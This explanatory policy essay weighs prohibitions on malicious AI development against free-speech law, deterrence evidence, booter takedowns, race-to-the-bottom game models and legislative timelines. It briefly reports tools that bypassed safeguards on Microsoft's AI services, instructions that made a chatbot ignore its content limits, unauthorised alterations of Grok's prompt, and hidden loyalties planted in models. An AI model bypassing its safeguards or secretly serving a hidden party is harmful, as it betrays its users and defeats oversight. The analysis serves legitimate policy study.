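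In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to each other. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The majority held that they were unlawful because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave applicants no prompt access to a court.

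The precedent has limited force because the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code is speech, but held that the government could regulate what the code does.

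The constitutional argument against prohibiting AI development is strongest for a paper that explains how to train a model, and perhaps for readable training code. It is weaker for the model's parameters, because nobody can read those billions of numbers as an idea, and weakest for running the model to defraud someone.

A related argument is that the First Amendment protects what models produce. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argues in *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* that outputs are information the public has a right to receive. Salib, a law professor who rejects this conclusion, lists scholars who treat outputs as the speech of a model's programmers, users or corporate owners. He warns that if they are right, the consequences for lawmaking could be dire. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's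 output as speech. The case later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), so no higher court reviewed the point.

The First Amendment does not protect fraud or sexual images of real children. But in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images that appear to show children, in part because it covered images that were not obscene and involved no real child. An American version of Britain's offence, which extends to generators of some cartoons, could therefore face a serious constitutional challenge. A ban on generators trained on photographs of real abuse would be much less vulnerable.

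### Export controls on intrusion software

A dispute over export controls tested the claim that prohibitions hinder protective work. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2013) that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software", roughly software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

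The drafters controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop would not be an illegal exporter. The control on technology caused most of the trouble, because it could cover an explanation of how to exploit a flaw, which is what a researcher sends to the company that has to fix it.

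When the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015, many security researchers and companies objected. The rule would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Researchers might have needed one to report a flaw to a foreign company, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. That autumn, legal doubts about the controls led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that awards researchers prizes for revealing flaws.

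The United States never put the draft into force and went back to renegotiate. In December 2017 the member countries exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks, and narrowed the control on software. The American version took effect in March 2022.

The controls had some effect. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, which then needed individual permission for sales outside the European Union. But the faulty wording lasted four years, and European researchers had been working under it since the end of 2014. The delay also weakened the attempt to restrain spyware, because the United States had no such control until more than eight years after agreeing to one.

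### Testing image models in Britain

British law on child abuse images also made it legally risky for AI developers to test their models' safeguards. A tester has to ask the model for forbidden images, and if the safeguards fail, the tester has made such an image, which is a crime. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) acknowledged that this liability kept developers from testing their models.

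On 12 November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to run these tests. The exemption became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* the following April. It also allows tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

Supporters of prohibitions can fairly reply that legislators fixed both problems without giving up the bans. In the earlier example, an exemption that cut the loss of honest researchers from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the number lost for each malicious builder stopped from 25 to 2.5.

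The harm from waiting is harder to measure. Offenders were already making realistic abuse images with AI in 2023, at least two years before the government proposed the exemption. In the first ten months of 2025, the foundation acted on 426 reports of such material, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The share of images in the most serious category rose from 41% to 56%. Nobody knows how many of these images would have been prevented by better testing. Testing would have done little about models that offenders tuned themselves, but it might have shown developers, before release, which models were easiest to abuse.

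The Wassenaar exemption depends on the activity, so anyone who reports a flaw can rely on it, whereas the British one depends on authorisation, so an independent researcher without ministers' approval still risks prosecution. Requiring approval is understandable for abuse images, since an offender could otherwise claim to be testing, but it limits the work to people the government already knows. Legislators could avoid much of the harm from delay by consulting testers and writing the exemption before the offence takes effect.

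### What the critics would do instead

The critics want existing laws enforced first. Thierer cites the Massachusetts attorney general, who announced in 2024 that the state's laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI as they do to anything else. Legislators can create a new offence at little immediate cost, but enforcement requires paying detectives, so the critics have reason to suspect that some new offences are a substitute for enforcement.

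Opponents of new prohibitions would also defend likely targets, since Thierer thinks the best answer to a technological risk is often more technology. A bank can call a customer back on a known number before making a large transfer, which thwarts a fraudster using a cloned voice wherever the model came from. This kind of defence works without identifying who built the model, but it is little help against child abuse imagery, because a child cannot protect a photograph that a stranger has already copied.

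Thierer otherwise relies on voluntary coordination through professional bodies, small groups of governments and standards such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. He suggests that an international body might audit developers and award a seal of approval to those who follow best practice. Such a seal might help a ministry choose a supplier, but someone selling a chatbot built for crime would have no reason to apply for one.

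## Whether malicious builders are caught and whether punishment deters others

Most criminals respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Criminologists have learned this mainly from studying street crime, and it matters for the new AI laws because their sponsors tend to publicize the maximum penalty. The online trade in cyberattacks, which police have tried to suppress for more than a decade, is a closer comparison to malicious AI development. The evidence on people who build malicious AI is so far limited to scattered cases.

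### Certainty and severity

Nagin's (2013) review for economists, *Deterrence*, found consistent evidence that crime falls when a city hires more police or deploys them better. Lengthening already long prison sentences had a modest effect at most. A later review by the research company NSI (2024) also ranks the certainty of punishment first, followed by its swiftness and then its severity.

Extra police reduce crime moderately. The economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary estimated in 2018 that 10% more officers in American cities means about 3.4% less violent crime and 1.7% less property crime. Some of that reduction comes from locking offenders up rather than deterring them.

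In a later essay, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. Three found no deterrent effect:

- Richmond, Virginia, sent people with criminal records who used guns to federal court, where sentences were much longer. This had no apparent effect on gun homicides.
- In Florida, penalties jump at 18, when adult courts take over, but offending hardly changed at that age.
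- Young American men who reached the age of adult punishment thought their chance of jail for car theft had risen by 5.2 percentage points. They did not clearly report committing less crime.

The last result counts slightly against certainty as well, though five points is a small change.

The other two studies did find an effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with only one. Nagin notes that the cost of imprisoning people for so long probably far exceeded the benefit. In a randomised trial, the threat of immediate jail, even for a short time, gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines.

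Nagin concludes that short prison sentences can deter crime and that each additional year adds less deterrence. He also thinks that arrest matters more than what follows, because an arrested person may lose friends, family and work whatever the judge decides.

Prison does not seem to deter the people sent there from reoffending. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 116 studies, Damon Petrich and colleagues found that offenders sent to prison reoffended as often as, or slightly more often than, those given probation or similar penalties.

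### What a longer maximum sentence would add

One possible reason for the weak effect of long sentences is that people care less about distant years. Suppose a builder gives each year in prison 20% less weight than the year before. A five-year sentence then feels like

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 years

If a builder gives each year in prison 20% less weight than the year before, a ten-year sentence feels like about 4.5 years and a twenty-year sentence like about 4.9. Doubling the maximum sentence from five years to ten makes the punishment feel a third more severe to him, and doubling it again adds only about a tenth. Doubling his chance of conviction would double the expected punishment at any sentence length. The 20% is an assumption, but any builder who discounts the future will show the same pattern.

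On Nagin's reading of the evidence, most of a prison sentence's deterrent effect comes from its first few years. The 20-year maximum in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would therefore probably deter little more than a 10-year one. Britain's new offence of making an abuse-image generator is different because it raises the maximum from nothing to five years.

A maximum sentence has uses besides deterrence. British courts, for example, can extradite people only for conduct that carries at least 12 months in prison. A legislature that wants foreign help in catching malicious builders therefore has good reason to set a maximum above such thresholds, though this doesn't justify going far beyond them.

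All these studies concern people who steal, fight or carry guns. A programmer who plans a product for months may consider the possible punishment more carefully than a teenager stealing a car, so its severity could matter more to him. He may also be more confident that he won't be caught.

### Police action against attack-for-hire websites

The most similar crime with good data is the sale of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell them for roughly $10 to $20 a month. Like sellers of criminal chatbots, booters let unskilled customers do something that once took skill, and many claim a lawful purpose, which for booters is testing whether a customer's own server can handle heavy traffic.

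*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how the number of attacks changed after police acted. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured servers, so the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre had set up decoy servers, which recorded the attackers' targets for five years from 2014. The researchers also collected the running totals of attacks that booters publish to impress customers.

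They then fitted a model to the weekly number of attacks recorded by the decoys between June 2016 and April 2019:

ln(expected attacks) = constant + 0.010 × week + effect of the month + effect of police action

The second term means attacks were growing by about 1% a week. For an FBI operation just before Christmas 2018, the last term was −0.393. Since e^(−0.393) is about 0.68, attacks were roughly 32% lower than expected from the trend and the season.

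This table's last column shows the fall in attacks multiplied by its duration, which gives the number of weeks' worth of attacks each action may have prevented.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration | Weeks' worth prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| A British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
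| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| A US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, alongside other police actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI arrests three operators and seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Harsher sentences did not produce larger falls in attacks. The vDOS defendant received a suspended sentence, and the Mirai author received community service, six months' home confinement and an order to pay $8.6 million. In April 2017 the operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, received two years in custody, but no significant fall in attacks followed. Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from well-publicised court cases.

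One of the measures that took the least effort had the longest-lasting effect. HackForums closed its booter section after an FBI agent phoned the owner, and sellers lost the main place where they advertised. Police action can also increase attacks. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in revenge.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran Google ads for people in Britain who searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The ads warned that such attacks are illegal. Growth in attacks on British targets stopped, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and its apparent effect faded soon after it ended.

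These results are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend and then matched them to events, so a chance dip near a court date could look like deterrence. The decoys also miss some types of attack. From March 2019 the booters' own totals kept rising while the decoys recorded little growth, probably because sellers had switched methods. But the differences between countries make chance a less likely explanation. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell clearly in the United States and most of the European countries studied but not in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens.

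### Takedowns since 2022

Booters often come back. After the 2018 operation, one reappeared within three days at an address registered six months earlier, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019).

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American and British police arrested seven people. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40%, but for six weeks at most.

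In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks hardly changed. The operators had learned from the first wave of seizures, so they set up replacement sites faster, and fewer used American companies to register their web addresses.

Operators replaced seized booter sites more easily than they won back customers, and the replacements attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors than the originals. Three-quarters of the people who tried to reach a seized site tried only one of them, so many may not have known where else to go. The National Crime Agency had also set up fake booter sites, which let people register and then warned them that they were dealing with the police. This may have made customers wary of every new site.

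The booter trade continued despite the takedowns. The two largest booters survived both waves, according to the Cambridge team's *Taking Down Booters* on Light Blue Touchpaper. Police seized 27 more booters in December 2024, and in April 2026 American and European authorities seized the web addresses of nearly four dozen, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

Booters may be easier to disrupt than most online crime. In the slides for *Booting the booters*, the researchers call it unusual for police action to work and explain that booters depend on a few people doing tedious, low-status work to keep servers running. A criminal chatbot that runs on the seller's server has a similar weakness, unlike a model that customers have downloaded.

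### The record for AI

Courts have given long sentences to people who used AI to make sexual images. In September 2026, a man who stocked drink machines in Georgia schools got 40 years after being convicted on 118 counts for altering pictures of children (Croft, *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*, 2026). The same month, a man in Utah got five years for possessing such images (Department of Justice, *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment*, 2026).

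James Strahler received 15 years in prison in the first sentencing under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law against publishing intimate images, real or artificial, without consent. His crimes also included threats of violence, according to *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). All three cases were about images or threats, not about building a model.

The best-documented action against suppliers is a civil suit that Microsoft filed against ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Microsoft later described the group, which it calls Storm-2139, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Creators wrote tools to bypass the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services, providers adapted and sold the tools, and users made sexual images, many of celebrities. The group accessed the services with login details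 stolen from paying customers.

The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Members then began blaming each other, and some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to implicate others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States and was preparing to refer suspects to prosecutors. Microsoft calls the effect on the group a powerful deterrent, but its evidence is a few weeks of messages from frightened members. Their fear may fade, as it did among booter customers after about six weeks.

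Other suppliers have faced action in several countries:

- **Nudification sites.** San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024. By June 2025 ten were offline or closed to Californians, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. The publication Indicator estimated a month later that 85 such sites were earning up to $36 million a year between them.
- **Abuse imagery.** Danish police arrested a man in November 2024 who allegedly sold access to AI-made abuse images that he had produced. His customers' details helped police in 19 countries to identify 273 suspects and arrest 25 by the following February.
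- **A sexual chatbot.** In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of a companion app, Alien Chat, to four years and to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit. They had written instructions that made a general-purpose model ignore its limits on sexual content. Both appealed.
- **Fake reviews.** The US Federal Trade Commission accused a writing service, Rytr, of giving its subscribers the means to deceive consumers with invented reviews. It barred the company from offering the feature in December 2024, then cancelled its own order a year later.

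The Danish case supports the main argument for pursuing suppliers, because one arrest led investigators to many customers. The Shanghai case is the clearest example of people being convicted for adapting a model, but many countries would not regard an erotic chatbot for adults as malicious.

The original WormGPT closed because a journalist exposed it, not because of an arrest. Criminals could still buy products called WormGPT, FraudGPT and GhostGPT in 2026, according to the security company Rapid7 (2026). Buyers cannot easily tell whether a product with a famous name comes from the original seller, an imitator or a swindler.

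The newest laws took effect only in 2026 and have had little time to produce cases. In Texas, developers who fix a violation within the 60-day cure period never appear in court, so court records will understate how often the state acts. If many developers do this, the records will also understate how effective the law is.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Campedelli argues that criminal liability is "relatively clearer" when people design a system to do harm than when harm emerges from the interaction of harmless systems. His example is an imagined team of AI agents that befriend people online, steal their passwords and empty their bank accounts. He is right that somebody is to blame in such a case, but convicting that person requires proof of who built the system and what it was for, and a court able to try them.

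Authorship is often the hardest thing to establish because builders use false names, but many are careless. Members of Storm-2139 gossiped that one of the providers had left his real name on two websites for programmers. The Canadian accused in May 2026 of running Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices used for attacks, had done little to separate his criminal identity from his real one, according to Krebs on Security. The public hears only about builders whom somebody has identified, so there may be many careful ones whom nobody can count.

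Proving purpose is easier when a product has one obvious use. In 2021 a Los Angeles jury convicted Matthew Gatrel, who ran a booter called DownThem and argued that his customers were responsible for how they used it. Prosecutors showed that he had advised customers on attacking other people's systems, and he was sentenced to two years in prison. The seller of a criminal chatbot is likely to leave similar evidence in advertisements and replies to complaints. Police can also buy a subscription and test it, as they did with booters.

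If no law covers the tool itself, prosecutors can treat the seller as an accessory to his customers' crimes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that in English law an accessory must have intentionally assisted or encouraged the crime. Almost any help or encouragement will do. In one case the Court of Appeal thought it would be enough for a husband to reply "oh goody" on hearing that someone planned to kill his wife. A seller can be guilty even if no court convicts the customer, but prosecutors must still show that he knew what kind of crime he was helping with.

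Convicting a developer is much harder when the software has many lawful users. Tornado Cash, for example, is a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and North Korean hackers had used it. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of its developers of running an unlicensed money-transfer business but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Jurors could have similar doubts about a developer whose image model has mostly innocent users.

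Constitutional rights can also limit prosecution. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man accused of keeping obscene AI-made images of children at home, because the Supreme Court has protected the private possession of obscene material since 1969. The government appealed the dismissal, and other charges, including producing the images, went ahead. Someone who tunes a model and never shares its output might raise the same defence.

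Jurisdiction limits what prosecutors can do even with good evidence. Of the four people Microsoft named, only the one in Britain lives somewhere that would normally extradite him to the United States. The United States has no extradition treaty with Iran or Vietnam and suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020.

The three requirements multiply. Suppose investigators identify 30% of builders, can reach 40% of those, and win 70% of the cases they bring. The chance of conviction is

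0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 8.4%

In an invented example, a new offence that guaranteed a conviction at every trial would raise a builder's chance of being convicted to 12%, while identifying twice as many builders would raise it to 16.8%. Wherever prosecutors already win most of their cases, funding detectives and making agreements with other countries will raise that chance more than another statute. Where no offence exists, the chance of conviction is zero, so it made sense for Britain to create an offence for abuse-image generators.

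Campedelli's comparison is also less secure for hidden loyalties, because an engineer who passes one off as a mistake moves the case from the category where blame is clear to the one where it is unclear. In a large company, he may escape blame because of what Krook calls the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can attribute it to one person.

### Which builders the evidence covers

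Nearly all the useful evidence is about sellers who want money. Booter operators told researchers in 2014 that they were not worried about the police. By 2022 many were worried or tired enough to give up, and 23 of the 48 booter sites that the FBI seized that December did not come back. Most booters earn very little, and an operator making a few hundred dollars a month has little reason to start again. A nudification business earning far more has more reason to rebuild, so the same police action would probably deter its owners less.

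Lone offenders who tune a model for their own use are harder to find because they don't leave the traces that sellers do. Police used other means to find the people who have received long sentences for making images.

Insiders with careers to lose should be the easiest to deter, if Nagin is right that arrest hurts people mainly by costing them work and reputation. The closest research is on corporate crime. In 2016, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and found that legal penalties alone had no clear effect, but that combining them with measures such as regular inspections reduced offending.

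The few known cases of tampering inside AI companies have had uneven consequences. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, dismissed an intern for allegedly sabotaging the training of its models and sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. That December he won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, for other work. In May 2025 someone at xAI altered Grok's instructions so that the chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company called the change unauthorised but did not name the person. Users noticed the change within hours, but a competent engineer planting a hidden loyalty in a model would make sure to conceal it from them.

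The research on sentences and booters provides little evidence about ideologues. Someone who builds a weapon for a cause may even welcome a trial as publicity.

Most prosecutors cannot reach state employees who stay in their own country. In 2018 the United States charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with hacking the Democratic Party, and Russia has not handed over any of them. Charges can still make travel risky. In July 2025 Italian police arrested a Chinese man at Milan's airport at the request of the United States, which accused him of hacking for China's Ministry of State Security. A programmer who wants to take holidays abroad or later work for a foreign company may hesitate to join such a project, but his government can usually find someone else to do the work.

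## Whether rules can act before competition settles practice

A rule against malicious AI prevents the most harm if it takes effect before people come to depend on what it forbids. Pessimists think competition usually makes that impossible. Suppose a company is deciding whether its image model should refuse to make sexualised pictures of real people. A filter would also block some harmless pictures and annoy paying customers, which would put the company at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't install one. If it expects them not to, it leaves its own out, and the rivals reason in the same way. Investors then put money into unfiltered products and customers get used to them. A legislature that later wants to reverse the practice has to overcome the industry's opposition.

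Google's abandoned promise on weapons followed much the same path, but any step in the argument can fail. An image company loses no lawful customers by refusing to train on photographs of abuse. A law can bind all rivals to the same restraint. Even a common practice is easy to reverse if few honest people earn their living from it. The argument is therefore strongest for permissive commercial products and military AI, and much weaker for systems that only criminals buy.

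### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily redirect a new technology but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. People had already built towns around the car when they came to understand its more serious harms.

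Collingridge thought that governments could still act. He advised them to favour technologies that would be easy to correct later, and to keep alternatives available in case they needed to switch. For AI, this is an argument for offering a new model through the developer's own service before publishing its weights, because the developer can shut down the service but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

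The first half of the dilemma hardly applies to most malicious AI. Legislators can still act too late, but they can't claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Nobody has to wait for evidence that an abuse-image generator is harmful, and the harm from a hidden loyalty in an army's software is also easy to foresee, although no serious case has come to light.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the pessimists' argument into mathematics. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

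c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilful one by taking fewer safety precautions.

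Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = s · e, so the team gains ε · s · e/µ. Against that, it adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams keep cutting precautions until the gain and the cost are equal:

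s · e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e · n)

At that point, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e · n), or zero if µ is at least e · n.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases in which the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care and weak ones gamble. For µ below en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is

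1 − µn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

If every team has full information, the most capable team always wins, but it has to be reckless enough that the second-place team gives up trying to overtake it. With a lead of Δ, its safety level can be only Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a close rival therefore takes hardly any precautions.

For µ = 1, which means that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

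| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this table, more teams and more enmity raise the danger. Surprisingly, so does more information, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to gamble. But extra teams can occasionally make the race safer. With µ = 5, e = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 3% for two teams but 1.3% for five, because only weak teams gamble in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

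The percentages mean little, since nobody can measure µ or e for real companies. The directions of the effects are more believable, and they support Armstrong and colleagues' recommendation that rivals build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects.

The model also suggests that a binding rule could make disaster much less likely, but that without inspection every team would be tempted to cheat. Suppose a regulator makes five hostile teams (µ = 1, e = 1) keep their precautions, s, at 0.9, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team loses the same amount from its score, so the most capable one still wins, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 10%. But a team that secretly halved its precautions to 0.45 would raise its chance of winning from 20% to about 65%. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.18 to 0.29, even with the greater risk of disaster.

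### When sanctions help and when they over-regulate

A rule can also be too strict. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues studied when regulation is worth having. They used an evolutionary model, in which teams gradually copy whichever strategy has been earning more instead of calculating the best choice. Teams race in pairs or larger groups over many rounds, each following either a SAFE or an UNSAFE strategy. An unsafe team moves faster but risks a disaster that destroys its winnings. It may also be found out in each round, which serves as a simple form of regulation.

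The main result is easy to derive for a short race between two teams in which the prize B is much larger than anything they earn on the way. Let v be the speed of an unsafe team compared with a safe one, and p the chance that it ends in disaster. Adjusting for speed, the average payoffs are:

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team earns | B/2 | 0 |
| An unsafe team earns | (1 − p) · v · B | (1 − p) · v · B/2 |

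Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > (1 − p) · v, which means

p > 1 − 1/v

But safety does not necessarily spread under that condition. In a population with equal numbers of both kinds, safe teams earn more on average only if 1/2 > (1 − p) · v + (1 − p) · v/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe teams are 50% faster, v is 1.5 and the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger is great enough that teams choose safety without being told to. Below 33%, the faster method is better for the teams as a group, and they choose it. Between the two, everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, but competition pushes them to be unsafe. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later overview, describes the same three regions and finds that only the middle one needs regulation.

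Suppose the risk is 50%. An unsafe team racing a safe one can expect 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the prize, compared with 0.5 if both were safe, so it has good reason to be unsafe. But if both teams are unsafe, each can expect only 0.375. A penalty heavy enough to make both act safely would therefore help them. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe teams can expect 0.6 each, and the same penalty would reduce that by a sixth, to 0.5.

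A regulator rarely knows which region it is in. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), Han and colleagues compared punishing unsafe teams with rewarding safe ones. Punishment could slow unsafe teams but could also suppress useful innovation, a problem that rewards often avoided. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports another solution, which is to punish teams for unsafe conduct only if they have voluntarily promised to be safe. In the model, this greatly reduces unsafe conduct in the middle region without over-regulating the low-risk one. Similarly, the US Federal Trade Commission can already act against a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise.

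The later study *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova et al., 2025) added journalists who investigate developers or regulators, and found that good reporting can partly substitute for official regulation if it is cheap enough to produce. That fits the closure of WormGPT after a journalist exposed its creator. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi et al., 2025) had language models play the developers, regulators and users. The models were less trusting and less cooperative than the equations predicted, though it is unclear how much a language model's choices reveal about a company's.

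Han's models assume that the unsafe team bears most of the harm from any disaster it causes, which makes the models too lenient for many real cases. If the public bears the harm instead, a 20% risk may be far too high even though the teams would accept it.

### Negligence and malice

All these models describe developers who neglect safety for the sake of speed but do not want a disaster. A team in *Racing to the Precipice* would always choose complete safety if it could still win. But a person who tunes an image model on abuse photographs intends the harm. Merging teams or reducing their rivalry would not change his mind, and he would never sign a voluntary commitment.

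Race models are still useful for understanding malicious AI in lawful organisations. Competition does not make an engineer want to plant a hidden loyalty in a system, but a company in a hurry may skip the second reviewer or the outside audit that would have caught the engineer.

Merging five projects into one should reduce corner-cutting, but it would make a hidden loyalty more valuable, as would licensing that favours a few large firms. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the dangerous knowledge is about how capable each team is, so inspectors who checked the teams' precautions without publishing their progress would not necessarily make the race worse. They could also catch both careless and malicious teams.

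### How long recent laws took

The recent laws on sexual imagery are a rough test of how quickly legislatures can act. The table starts from early discoveries or press reports, so the first victims may have been harmed earlier.

| Law | Harm documented | Proposed | Passed | Applied | From harm to application | From proposal to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: abuse-image generators | March 2023 | February 2025 | 29 April 2026 | No date set by late August 2026 | At least 41 months | At least 18 months |
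| UK: creating intimate deepfakes of adults | December 2017 | April 2024 | 19 June 2025 | 6 February 2026 | 98 months | 22 months |
| UK: nudification tools | June 2019 | December 2025 | 29 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 84 months | 6 months |
| EU: nudification and abuse-image systems | June 2019 | March 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 89 months | 9 months |

According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill* factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found a guide in March 2023 to making abuse images with a mainstream image model, which offenders were sharing widely on dark-web forums. In May the charity found a second guide, on building models from a personal collection of abuse images. The government announced the new offence covering abuse-image generators 23 months after the first discovery. The charity's confirmed reports of AI-generated abuse imagery rose from 51 in 2023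 to 245 in 2024.

When ministers announced the plan, they said Britain would be the first country to ban such tools (Jacques, *New laws to crack down on AI-generated child sex abuse materials*, 2025). Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who had campaigned for the offence, called it the result of a long fight and credited a specialist police unit with alerting her to the problem. Police had therefore recognised the harm well before ministers acted. The government introduced the bill on 25 February 2025 (Home Office, *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, 2025), and Parliament took another 14 months to pass it.

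A Conservative government first proposed the offence of creating intimate deepfakes, but its bill lapsed when it called an election in May 2024. Labour's version became law in June 2025 but did not take effect for more than seven months. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), by the law firm Wiggin, reports that critics accused the government of delay and credits the Grok controversy with finally prompting action. A minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 15 January and the offence took effect 22 days later, so the last step evidently needed very little time once ministers wanted to take it.

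The European ban on nudification apps was faster. It was not in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The governments of the member states added it to their negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* reports that the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May and completed adoption on 29 June, and that the ban applied from 2 December. The European Commission announced its start in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban therefore applied 264 days after the governments added it, of which 55 came before the political agreement and 209 were for formal approval, publication and time for companies to prepare.

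The laws that passed quickly were attached to legislation already in progress. British ministers added the nudification offence to a bill before Parliament, and European negotiators added their ban to a regulation already under discussion for other reasons. A legislature starting with a new bill would probably need much longer. The table also includes only successful proposals, which makes the process look quicker than it is for the average bill.

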